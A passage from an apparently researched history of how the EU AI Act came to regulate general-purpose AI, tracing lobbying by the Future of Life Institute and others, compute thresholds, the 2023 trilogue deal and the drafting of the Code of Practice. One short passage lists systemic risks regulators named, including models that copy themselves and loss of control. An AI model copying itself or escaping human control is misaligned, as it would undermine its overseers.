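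Because general-purpose systems had no specific intended purpose, the French draft regulated them by their possible uses. If a system might be used as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, its original provider had to meet most of the high-risk requirements. Where those requirements referred to the intended purpose, the provider had to consider possible high-risk uses instead. It had to manage risks, govern its training data, write technical documentation and keep it for ten years, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also had to monitor the system after sale and give companies building on it the information they needed to comply. The draft left out the requirements on automatic logs and human oversight, which depend more on the finished product.

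The draft differed considerably from what the Institute had requested two months earlier:

| | Institute's request, March 2022 | French draft, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All general-purpose AI systems | Those that may be used as, or within, high-risk systems |
| Requirements | Article 15 in full, the others as far as possible | Most of the high-risk requirements, including Article 15 |
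| Check before sale | Assessment involving an outside body | The provider's own internal check |
| Small and medium-sized providers | No exemption | Exempt |
| Providers that rule out high-risk uses | Still covered | Exempt, if they act in good faith |

The last exemption could have let a provider avoid most of the duties by excluding all high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, in its instructions. France added two safeguards. The exclusion would not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system, though regulators would have had to prove that it had such reason. A provider that learned of a statistically significant trend of misuse would also have had to act against it.

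### How much credit the Institute can claim

The Institute announced the news under the heading "France backs major FLI position". Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, wrote that the Institute had advocated the change since the Commission's first draft, but did not say that France acted because of the Institute.

The timing is consistent with the Institute having influenced the French draft. The Institute had objected to the gap in 2021 and published draft articles in March 2022, and France's text came in May. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a shorter paper repeating the March proposals, can hardly have started the process, though. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022), an entry in the think tank's timeline of the law, dates it to 1 May, twelve days before the French text. The paper itself reports that France was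 already reviewing comments from member states and considering moving the Slovenian article to 4a.

The Institute and France probably both took their list of general-purpose functions from the Council's earlier text, so their similar wording does not show that the Institute influenced France. The Institute defined a general-purpose system as one able to perform "generally applicable functions", and its list of examples ran from recognising images and speech to answering questions and translating. The French definition lists the same functions in the same order, as does the recital to the Slovenian draft of November 2021, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces. France made only one substantial change to the phrase, from systems "able to" perform such functions to systems "intended by the provider" to do so, and this moved it away from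 the Institute's version.

The similarities in substance are better evidence of influence. The Institute's proposals and France's text both put duties on the original developer, included Article 15, and made the developer responsible before the system reached the market. However, the Institute did not get the outside assessment it wanted, and France's text contained exemptions that the Institute had not proposed.

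There is little evidence from inside the negotiation. Brakel and Uuk named France among the governments they had engaged with, so they had some contact before the draft appeared, but they did not say what they discussed or with whom. The French presidency's explanatory note mentions no outside group and presents the change as a better balance of obligations between the developers of general-purpose systems and the companies that use them in high-risk products. The Institute's own papers attribute a very similar argument to ALLAI.

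Other people and organisations could also have prompted the change. ALLAI and Renda had made the case publicly, Voss had a draft in the Parliament, and several governments had commented on the Slovenian article. There was also an obvious economic interest, since most of the developers were American and many of the companies that would have borne the costs were European. France would probably have rewritten Article 52a without the Institute, though perhaps with less attention to the developers' duties.

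The Institute can therefore claim to have advocated early and persistently for covering general-purpose AI, when it thought hardly anyone else was working on the subject. It supplied usable legal text and helped bring the question before the Parliament. The evidence does not support crediting it with the French draft, still less with the draft's details.

### From the French draft to the Council's position

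The Institute kept pressing for stricter rules. On 31 May 2022, Uuk and Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* in Euractiv, an EU news outlet (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022). They opened with a large language model that Meta had just released to researchers. They argued that the first compromise text still failed to address the harms of general-purpose systems, and that the obligations should fall mainly on developers. The joint byline shows that the Institute's cooperation with rights groups went beyond signing statements.

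Czechia took over the presidency in July and continued with the French approach. In a September letter published by BSA, a trade association for software companies, industry signatories objected that the Czech text would impose most of the Act's requirements on all general-purpose AI, whatever its risk or use. They wanted duties to depend on a tool's intended purpose, as in the Commission's proposal. Their objection had some merit, because almost any general-purpose system may end up in a high-risk product.

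*Regulating AI in Undefined Terms*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports on a roundtable whose participants also generally found the proposed definition too broad and vague. They included Kai Zenner, who worked for Voss, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who observed that the term had meanings beyond those in the proposed law.

By autumn 2022, interest in the subject had spread well beyond specialists. Images from generators such as DALL·E and Stable Diffusion had filled social media, and Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI* described the treatment of such systems as hotly debated. On 25 October, the Future of Life Institute published a joint letter from civil society, *Civil society letter GPAIS October 2022* (2022), six weeks before ministers settled their position. Politico covered the Institute again in November, this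 time describing it as a lobbying group backed by Musk, which overstates his share of its funding.

The Council's general approach of 6 December 2022 kept general-purpose AI in the law but postponed the duties. Systems that might be used as, or within, high-risk systems would have to meet certain high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission had adopted an implementing act (a detailed rule made under powers the law gives it) to determine how those requirements applied. The Commission would first hold a consultation and carry out an impact assessment. Providers could still avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in good faith. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) later objected to this loophole.

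The Council's text kept developers within the scope of the law, as the Institute, ALLAI and rights groups had asked, but gave companies more time and another chance to influence the rules. Its definition also had supporters outside the AI safety community. More than 50 signatories of a later expert brief, reported in Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, considered it a good model because it covered more than chatbots. But the text did not yet have a separate class for the most capable models, the part of the final Act closest to the Institute's worries about extreme risk.

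### The ban on manipulative AI

The Future of Life Institute had less success with its second request. The Commission had proposed banning AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. The Institute thought this was too narrow because most manipulation isn't subliminal, companies rarely set out to cause harm, and some of the damage falls on society more than on any individual.

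Its main example was Facebook, whose internal research had found that automated recommendations led to 64% of all joins to extremist groups. Facebook had not designed its recommendations for that purpose, so a ban that required intent would not have applied. The Institute's example of harm to society was Cambridge Analytica's targeting of voters in the Brexit referendum.

The Institute's alternative removed the reference to subliminal techniques and the requirement of intent, and added "society at large" to the possible victims. The Institute accepted Voss's proposal to limit the ban to significant harm, but opposed his phrase "with the objective to". Its text was carelessly drafted, because it would have banned any system that significantly distorts a person's behaviour "or" is likely to cause significant harm. Read literally, the ban covered a faulty AI braking system in a car, even though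 such a system doesn't manipulate anyone.

The Slovenian draft extended a separate ban, on exploiting vulnerable groups, to cover people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. This did not meet the Institute's request, but the manipulation ban in Article 5 of the final Act came closer. It covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, and applies when distorting behaviour is either the objective or the effect. The harm must be significant, as both Voss and the Institute had wanted, but it must fall on a person or a group of persons, not on society at large. The ban would probably still allow a recommendation system that steers users towards extremist groups without deceiving them or using techniques meant to manipulate them.

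## 2023: from ChatGPT to the political agreement

The Council had settled its position on general-purpose AI too early to react to ChatGPT. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the December 2023 deal, points out that the Parliament was slower, so its members had time to take the new models into account. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) traces the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models to the arrival of ChatGPT and similar products during the negotiations.

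### The pause letter and the Parliament's reply

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, eight days earlier. The signatories included Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The laboratories carried on training. The letter also asked for measures that only governments could take: new regulators for AI, oversight of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power, and a system of outside audits.

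The Act's two lead negotiators in the Parliament, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, replied on 17 April in an open letter with ten other members working on the legislation. They distanced themselves from some of the Institute's more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI was developing fast enough to need serious political attention. They promised rules in the Act specifically for foundation models, and asked President Biden and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to call a world summit on AI.

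This is the best evidence that people inside the negotiation noticed the Institute. But the members agreed with its call for political attention, and did not credit it with any particular rule. Euractiv had reported in mid-March, about a week before the letter, that the two rapporteurs were already circulating obligations for providers of general-purpose AI, so the letter did not give them the idea, though it may have helped them win over other political groups.

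### Critics of the letter who wanted the same rules

Some sharp critics of the pause letter also wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, signed a statement against the letter with her co-authors on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models. They accused the Institute of dwelling on hypothetical risks and ignoring harms that companies were already causing.

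Two weeks later Gebru helped write a policy brief for EU lawmakers with others, including researchers from the AI Now Institute, an American group that studies the social effects of AI. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023) argued that a company building on a model cannot fix flaws introduced during training, because it usually can't see the training data. If a model has memorised people's phone numbers or medical documents, every product built on it may leak them. The brief therefore argued that the model's developers should be responsible for their data and design choices, and that a standard legal disclaimer should not release them from that responsibility.

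Maximilian Gahntz, a researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, was one of the brief's lead authors, and the foundation counted 57 other signatories. Another lead author, Irene Solaiman, worked for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, so support for the rules extended beyond charities.

Gebru and colleagues wrote about hate speech, privacy, discrimination and large companies that shift responsibility onto small ones. They did not mention extinction or loss of control. The Institute had used some of their arguments since 2021, but it can't claim sole credit for the demand to cover general-purpose AI, because its critics were making it independently. By April 2023 lawmakers were hearing that demand from both camps, while the news was full of stories about ChatGPT.

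The two camps differed on which models mattered. Gebru and colleagues wanted a definition broad enough to cover mundane software, such as a statistical model that predicts health risks from hospital data or allocates welfare benefits. They also warned against narrow tests that companies could treat as a box-ticking exercise. A special class for the few most powerful models does little for someone whom a welfare algorithm has wrongly flagged. Any distinctive effect the AI safety community had on the Act is more likely to be in that special class than in the decision to cover general-purpose AI at all.

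### Article 28b

The Parliament's lead committees agreed their text on 11 May 2023. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy (2023) described its duties for providers of foundation models as perhaps the most significant change from the Commission's and Council's versions. The full Parliament endorsed the text on 14 June. The new Article 28b applied to every foundation model, whatever its size or use, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* summarises the main duties. Providers would have had to:

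- look for foreseeable harm to people's health, safety and rights, and to the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and reduce it, involving independent experts in the work;
- document any risks that they could not mitigate;
- if the model generated content, disclose that AI had produced it, design the model so that it did not generate illegal content, and publish a summary of copyrighted training data.

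The list of risks covers most of what Gebru and her co-authors had written about. It does not explicitly mention weapons or loss of control, although "safety" could include both. The involvement of independent experts was closer to the outside assessment the Institute had requested, but no outside body had to issue a certificate before sale.

The Institute welcomed Article 28b but objected to its scope. Brakel and Uuk pointed out in July that the Parliament defined a foundation model as one trained on "broad data at scale", which might exclude a model trained in a simulated environment. They also thought the foundation-model duties would not apply to Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic, because Anthropic sold it only as a stand-alone product. A developer could then avoid those duties by refusing to let European companies build on its model.

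### Extinction risk in von der Leyen's speech

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity that had received grants from Open Philanthropy, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

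Von der Leyen quoted the sentence in her State of the Union speech to the Parliament on 13 September. She used it to argue for international cooperation, including a global panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change. She called the AI Act a blueprint for the world and asked the negotiators to adopt it quickly, but did not ask for any additions.

The speech shows that the AI safety community's main worry had reached the top of the Commission, which two months later drafted a compromise with special rules for models that carry systemic risk. It is little evidence of anything more, because the president's speechwriters were not the officials drafting the Act, and the speech did not mention tiers or thresholds. The companies that the Act would regulate had also backed the statement, so its success does not show how much influence came from safety charities and how much from industry.

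### Where the tiers came from

Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and had to find a position between the Parliament's duties for all foundation models and the Council's narrower text. On 17 October it sent governments a paper with possible compromises for the trilogue a week later, according to Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023). The paper proposed three tiers. All foundation models would have transparency duties, and "very capable" ones would have additional requirements, according to European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a response on behalf of AI companies. The remaining tier covered general-purpose systems "at scale", meaning those with very many users.

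Several groups close to the AI safety community had published similar ideas. The Future Society, which the Future of Life Institute helped to fund, proposed tiered rules for general-purpose AI in a September paper, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG), a Spanish-speaking organisation that works on catastrophic risk, sent the negotiators a draft definition of a "frontier model". The definition covered highly capable foundation models whose training compute exceeded a threshold to be set by an official benchmarking authority.

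The AI safety community did not lobby as a bloc on tiering. In July, Brakel and Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, the best-funded safety group in Brussels, argued against dividing general-purpose AI into classes with different burdens, and they did not ask for a compute threshold. Spain proposed a different form of tiering three months later.

Tiers also made political sense. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) observed that the stricter duties would mainly affect the leading AI companies, most of which were not European. Tiering let the Parliament keep strong rules for OpenAI and Google while governments told their own start-ups that they would have little to do. The EU had used the same design a year earlier in the Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on the very largest online platforms, so Spanish officials could have got the idea from that law alone.

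### Where the compute threshold came from

The idea of using training compute as a legal criterion is easier to trace. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, suggested that any foundation model trained with more than, say, 10^26 operations might have dangerous capabilities. Its lead author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded, and several co-authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) notes that both scholars and AI laboratories supported such thresholds.

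*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* goes further and credits a "Center for AI Governance", presumably the Oxford think tank, with introducing the suggestion. The paper cited in its footnote doesn't support this. That paper measured how quickly training compute had grown since the 1950s and did not propose a law, though one of its authors, Lennart Heim, also worked at the Oxford centre.

Compute thresholds were under discussion in the EU talks by October at the latest, because Google (2023) argued that month that compute, training data and user numbers were all unsuitable as thresholds. President Biden signed the American executive order that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the first working example of a compute threshold later that month, on 30 October. The order therefore did not introduce the idea to the EU talks, but it probably made the idea easier to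 defend. In early November Tudorache and Benifei drafted four criteria with firm thresholds for identifying "high-impact" models, according to *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*, a notice from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The choice of number mattered a great deal. Negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, which takes the range from a Future Society paper. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens shows how far apart these are:

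- A small model with 1 billion parameters and 170 billion tokens needs 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^11, or about 10^21 operations.
- GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, needed about 3 × 10^23.
- GPT-4 needed about 2 × 10^25, according to an outside estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

A threshold of 10^21 would have covered much of the industry, including many start-ups and some universities. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered no model then on the market, as far as outsiders could tell. The threshold of 10^25 covered GPT-4 and perhaps one or two others.

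The 10^25 threshold appears in a draft of 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). The draft marks its changes against an earlier Commission proposal, so Commission officials wrote at least part of the underlying text. No public document shows who chose the number. A reasonable guess is that someone wanted a round figure just below GPT-4's training compute, which would explain why the EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one.

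On this evidence, the idea of a compute criterion very probably came from the AI safety community and researchers at the AI companies. No public evidence shows that a safety group persuaded a particular official to adopt it or proposed the 10^25 threshold. The Future Society met the Commission three times in the ten weeks before the deal, but the entries for those meetings list the subject only as the AI Act.

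In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments.

### How "systemic risk" got its meaning

The word "systemic" in the upper tier's name does not show whether the Institute or someone else put it there, because at least four earlier sources had used it. The Institute's Brakel and Uuk had asked in July for rules on "systemic risks to society as a whole", but they cited the Digital Services Act as their model, and that law already used the term. Gebru and colleagues had also described the risks of general-purpose AI as "inherently systemic", meaning that they affected whole populations. *Governing General Purpose AI*, from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung,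 had used the same label for different problems, including concentration of power and ideological uniformity, according to a summary by Gstrein and colleagues.

The 6 December draft's explanation of the term lists risks that had not appeared in Article 28b: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The last phrase comes word for word from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU had signed at a British summit on AI safety on 1 November. Most of the rest comes from a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments had published two days before the summit. The G7 list resembles promises that seven American AI companies had made to the White House in July.

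The AI safety community's concerns therefore entered the Act at least partly by an indirect route. Its researchers had spent years persuading governments and AI companies to take these risks seriously, and EU negotiators then copied the wording that governments had agreed. Lobbying registers in Brussels would not show this kind of influence.

### The companies and the three governments

Technology companies already opposed rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, as the 2022 letter published by BSA shows. OpenAI told EU officials the same year that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents *Time* published in June 2023. In its October paper, Google wanted duties only for systems that customers used in high-risk applications. For the most advanced models, it recommended a code of practice that the Commission would develop with industry and AI experts.

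The companies had far more access than anyone else. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory reports in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that in 2023 corporate interests accounted for 66% of MEPs' meetings on AI, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022, and industry for 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI. Google's chief executive met three commissioners in one day. These figures measure only access, and the Parliament adopted Article 28b despite that access.

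European start-ups were more effective opponents. Mistral AI, a French developer founded in 2023, opened a Brussels lobbying office that summer and put Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, in charge of EU relations. O also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would harm Europe's competitiveness. Vranken writes that O played a key role in persuading the French government, and that the start-up Aleph Alpha put similar pressure on the German government.

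After the trilogue of 24 October, the tiered approach looked close to agreement. Spain presented a draft on 5 November and added a supervision plan two days later. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes that plan, under which the Commission alone would enforce the rules and could demand access to a model. Bareis (2023) recounts that France, Germany and Italy then refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models, and the talks broke down on 10 November. Other member states had also objected, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*.

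The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper that became public on 18 November. They argued that the law should regulate applications of AI because the risk lies in how people use the technology rather than in the technology itself. Developers of foundation models would follow a code of conduct and publish "model cards", short documents that describe what a model can do and where it fails. They would face no sanctions at first. The governments called this approach "mandatory self-regulation" (Stanford CRFM, 2023).

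There were arguments for their position besides helping Mistral. The Commission's original proposal had regulated uses of AI, and a young company with a few dozen employees would have found Article 28b's duties much harder to meet than Google would. But the paper went further than was needed to protect small companies, because its lighter rules would have applied equally to OpenAI.

### The answer from safety and rights groups

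The Future of Life Institute replied within days. In *Protect the EU AI Act* it took on the three governments' arguments one by one:

- OpenAI and others charge customers for access to their models, so models are products and a product law can cover them.
- Companies can leave a voluntary code when they like, as the social network X had done with the EU's code on disinformation.
- Developers had used model cards since 2019, and nobody outside the company checks them.

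It also warned that models could give people instructions for making malware, weapons or pathogens. The Institute's May 2022 paper had covered only bias, privacy and chatbots that gave harmful advice. By the end of 2023 the Institute evidently thought lawmakers would listen to arguments about extreme risks.

Rights groups were making much the same case against self-regulation. The Institute joined Corporate Europe Observatory, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and others in signing a letter to the negotiators, which the campaign network Avaaz published as *Big Tech companies are threatening the AI Act*. The signatories asked for binding rules for general-purpose models and a duty on everyone using high-risk AI to assess its effect on fundamental rights. The second request did not concern extreme risk. The Mozilla Foundation separately supported the tiers, arguing that small companies shouldn't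 have to fix flaws in models they did not build.

European business was also divided. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represented 45,000 enterprises, did not want the burden to fall on companies that use foundation models, and the Future of Life Institute quickly pointed this out. The Alliance's position probably influenced the three governments more than anything the Institute said, because it undercut the governments' claim to speak for European industry.

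The Parliament's negotiators had the strongest position because no law could pass without them. They accepted a code of conduct but insisted on binding duties as well. According to Agence Europe, they wanted rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing for models with systemic risk.

### The December compromise

The Commission tried to break the deadlock on 19 November with a draft that moved the tiers from foundation models to general-purpose AI and introduced codes of practice for models with systemic risk. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reports that the three governments still did not support the Spanish version when ambassadors prepared to discuss it on 1 December. The final trilogue, which Gstrein and colleagues describe as an unprecedented 36-hour marathon, began on 6 December and ended on the night of 8 to 9 December.

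The draft before the negotiators already contained both tiers of duties, much as they stand in the final Act. It gave providers two weeks to notify the Commission once a model met the criteria for systemic risk. It also required providers of upper-tier models to report energy consumption, which is not a separate obligation in Article 55 of the final Act.

Each side got part of what it wanted. The Parliament got binding duties for every general-purpose model, and its November demands on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing all appear in the upper tier. France, Germany and Italy did not get self-regulation, but they got codes that providers can use to show compliance, an exemption for many open-source models, and a threshold that spared most European developers. They also partly got the period without sanctions they wanted, since the Commission could not fine providers until a year after the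 duties began to apply.

In *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, Wang (2025) argues that the deal was a retreat brought about by European start-ups. Wang argues that they succeeded where American companies had failed because they had better access to national governments, which saw them as more trustworthy. This fits the order of events, but the December deal was a retreat only in comparison with the Parliament's June text. It was much stricter than the Commission's 2021 proposal or the Slovenian exemption, and the start-ups lost on their main demand.

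Google asked for a code of practice in October, a month before the Commission proposed one, and Article 56 of the final Act provides for one. Few people would say that Google wrote that article, even though the timing and wording fit. Google wanted a code to replace most binding duties, whereas the Act's code helps providers comply with them, and the EU had used similar codes before. Claims about safety groups' influence call for the same caution.

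Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, congratulated the negotiators in his *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) but criticised the rules on foundation models and open source. Other scholars questioned the training compute threshold. CERRE doubts that compute is a sufficient, or even a necessary, criterion for a model's risk.

### What the Institute asked for and what it got

Brakel and Uuk published the Institute's requests for the trilogues in July 2023, so they can be compared with the final Act. In the table, a "notified body" is an independent organisation that a member state authorises to check products before sale. "Know-your-customer" checks, which banks use against money laundering, would have required developers to find out how other companies were using their models and to cut off companies that created risks.

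| Request, July 2023 | Final Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One regime for all general-purpose AI | One definition (Article 3(63)), but extra duties for models with systemic risk (Articles 51 and 55) | Partly adopted |
| Know-your-customer checks | No such duty in Article 53 or 55 | Rejected |
| Third-party assessment by a notified body | Providers evaluate their own models (Article 55(1)(a)); the Commission can order an evaluation afterwards (Article 92) | Rejected |
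| Duties in the law itself, not in later implementing acts | Articles 53 and 55 contain the duties; a code adds detail (Article 56) | Adopted |
| No exemption for providers that rule out high-risk uses | No such exemption in Article 53 or 55 | Adopted |
| A new, independent EU agency | An AI Office within the Commission (Articles 3(47) and 64) | Partly adopted |

The two rejected requests were the ones most specific to the Institute, and would have burdened the large developers most. The negotiators left out know-your-customer checks even though, as Brakel and Uuk noted, OpenAI and Microsoft had publicly supported versions of them.

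The Institute's strongest claim to influence concerns the duties in the law itself. It had asked for these since 2021 and published draft articles in March 2022, before any official text imposed duties on developers, so it passes the test of timing. The adopted text also matches the request, although the Act leaves much of the detail to the code. Insiders have given the claim little support. In their April letter, Tudorache, Benifei and their colleagues acknowledged the Institute's role in raising the alarm, but no negotiator is on record as crediting it with Article 53 or 55. The claim fails the test of other explanations, because the Parliament had already put duties into Article 28b by July 2023, when ChatGPT was in the headlines and rights groups were asking for the same thing. Along with many others, the Institute probably helped keep the duties in the Act when three large governments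 tried to remove them.

The same is largely true of the exemption for providers that rule out high-risk uses. The Institute opposed it from the beginning, as did Gebru and colleagues, who called it a dangerous loophole. It made little sense anyway once the duties no longer depended on high-risk use.

The single definition shows why matching words prove little about influence. The Institute's version and the final one both refer to a wide range of distinct tasks, and both apply however the provider puts the product on the market. But Brakel and Uuk explained that they had assembled their definition from the Council's and the Parliament's texts, so the negotiators already had the same words. The final definition closes the gap that worried the Institute, since it covers Claude as well as GPT-4. No insider has publicly credited the Institute with that, and the Commission's decision in November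 to build the tiers on general-purpose AI explains it at least as well as the Institute's influence would.

The Parliament had already proposed an AI Office in June when the Institute supported the proposal in its July paper and asked for more independence and a formal role for civil society. The Institute cared most about independence, but the AI Office is part of the Commission and has no legal independence from it. The Commission had its own interest in this arrangement, because it gave the Commission sole power to supervise the world's largest AI companies.

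## 2024 to 2025: writing the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not specify which risks to look for, how to test for them or how much risk is too much. The negotiators left those questions to a Code of Practice, so its drafters would decide much of what the law required of companies such as OpenAI and Google.

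The EU usually leaves such technical detail to standards bodies, which can take years to write it. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a think-tank policy brief, explains that this was far too slow for duties that would apply from August 2025, so the Code had to provide the detail instead.

### Why a voluntary code has legal weight

Providers must comply with the Act, and signing the Code is a voluntary way to make compliance easier to demonstrate. In its Q&A on the Code, the European Commission promises that the AI Office will focus on whether signatories keep to the text, which makes enforcement more predictable and reduces paperwork. During the first year, if signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and would not accuse them of breaking the Act. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission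 gained the power to impose fines.

The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* warns that proving compliance without the Code may take more work and time, and Soder and Prović expect regulators to look harder at companies that do not sign. The AI Office can check a signatory's work against the Code's detailed text, for example on whether testers had enough time with the model. A company with an equally powerful model that does not sign has to persuade the AI Office that its own way of finding and reducing risks satisfies Article 55, without knowing beforehand what the Office will accept.

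However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) state in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A European technical standard would give companies more assurance. According to the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), following a suitable standard should bring a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume a company complies unless they find otherwise.

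The Code also needed official approval. The AI Office and the member states' AI Board had to assess whether it was adequate. The Commission could then give it general validity through an implementing act or, if the Code fell short, write common rules itself. According to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page, the Commission and the Board found it adequate. Public authorities therefore made the final decision, but the experts delivered their text only three weeks before the duties began to apply, and rejecting it then would have left companies with no guidance.

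### Who drafted the Code

The AI Office began the drafting process in July 2024 with an open call for participants. Companies and non-profit organisations could join if they were on the Transparency Register and had a sufficient link to the EU. Academics and other experts could join as individuals from anywhere in the world. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on 30 September, and the Commission eventually counted more than 1,400 participants.

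A group of that size can comment on a text but can't write one. The AI Office therefore appointed 13 outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and asked them to turn the participants' comments into successive drafts. The first group dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern every provider. The other three dealt with systemic risk and together produced the safety and security chapter. The Commission's announcement, which the news site IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced, gave these affiliations:

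| Working group | Name and role | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, co-chair | ELLIS Alicante Foundation |
| | Alexander Peukert, co-chair | Goethe University Frankfurt |
| | Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair | Stanford University |
| | Céline Castets-Renard, vice-chair | University of Ottawa |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald, chair | Medical University of Vienna |
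| | Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| | Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | Independent |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, chair | Université de Montréal and Mila |
| | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | KIRA Center, Berlin |
| | Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | University of Cambridge |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake, chair | Stanford University |
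| | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | Center for a New American Security |
| | Anka Reuel, vice-chair | Stanford University |

Several of the nine people in the last three groups had worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Rajkumar co-founded the British government's AI Safety Institute, and Zacherl helped build its research team. Privitera was the lead writer of an international scientific report on AI safety that 30 countries supported. Bengio had signed the 2023 pause letter. Among the others, Ziosi had studied algorithmic bias for her doctorate, and Schaake had spent ten years in the European Parliament. The announcement lists human rights as a research subject for only one of the 13, Castets-Renard, and she worked on copyright.

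The announcement names no funders for any of these institutions. One documented link to an AI safety donor is through Anderljung, the lead author of the 2023 paper that suggested a compute threshold. Open Philanthropy had funded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and GovAI's staff page, *Markus Anderljung*, lists him as its director of policy and research during his time as a vice-chair. The announcement, however, gives his affiliation as an adjunct fellowship at an American security think tank and mentions GovAI only among his earlier posts.

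### What the independence test covered

The AI Office's three criteria for choosing the chairs were expertise, ability to do the job, and independence. Its announcement added geographical diversity and gender balance. The call required candidates to have "no financial interest or other interest" that could affect their impartiality, and to declare any direct or indirect interests related to the Code. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) later summed up the test as "independence (including absence of financial interests)".

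The call does not mention philanthropic funding. An expert who owned shares in an AI company would clearly have had a financial interest, but this is much less clear for someone whose salary came from a non-profit that depended on a donor with strong opinions about AI regulation. The phrase "other interest" is broad enough to cover that funding, and the AI Office may have asked about it privately. But the call said only that the AI Office "might" publish the declarations, so outsiders could not count on seeing what candidates had disclosed.

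The chairs also worked without pay. The call described weekly commitments and intensive periods of drafting over about eight months, and the work took longer than that. Their living costs had to be covered by someone else, usually a university or a non-profit. Unpaid work like this is easier for people whose employers consider AI policy part of their job than for a freelance lawyer or the only technology specialist at a small rights group. The lack of pay narrows the pool of people who can apply, though it does not make the chairs less independent.

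Soder and Prović nevertheless see the arrangement as a possible improvement on standards bodies, which usually allow little public input and may charge fees that small organisations can't afford. Deciding what counts as a systemic risk is partly a moral judgement, and they cite surveys in which 82% of American voters said technology executives cannot regulate themselves and 63% thought government regulators don't understand new technology well enough. Independent experts who have to listen to everyone could address both complaints. Soder and Prović also warn that participation can become tokenism.

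The harder objection is that the 13 experts were not accountable. Voters can remove a member of Parliament, and a company can challenge an official's decision in court, but nobody elected the experts, and neither the Parliament nor the Council voted on their text. This matters little when experts decide how long a safety test should last, but more when they decide whether companies must examine the risk of discrimination, because the legislators thought they had already decided that.

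### Which risks must providers always assess?

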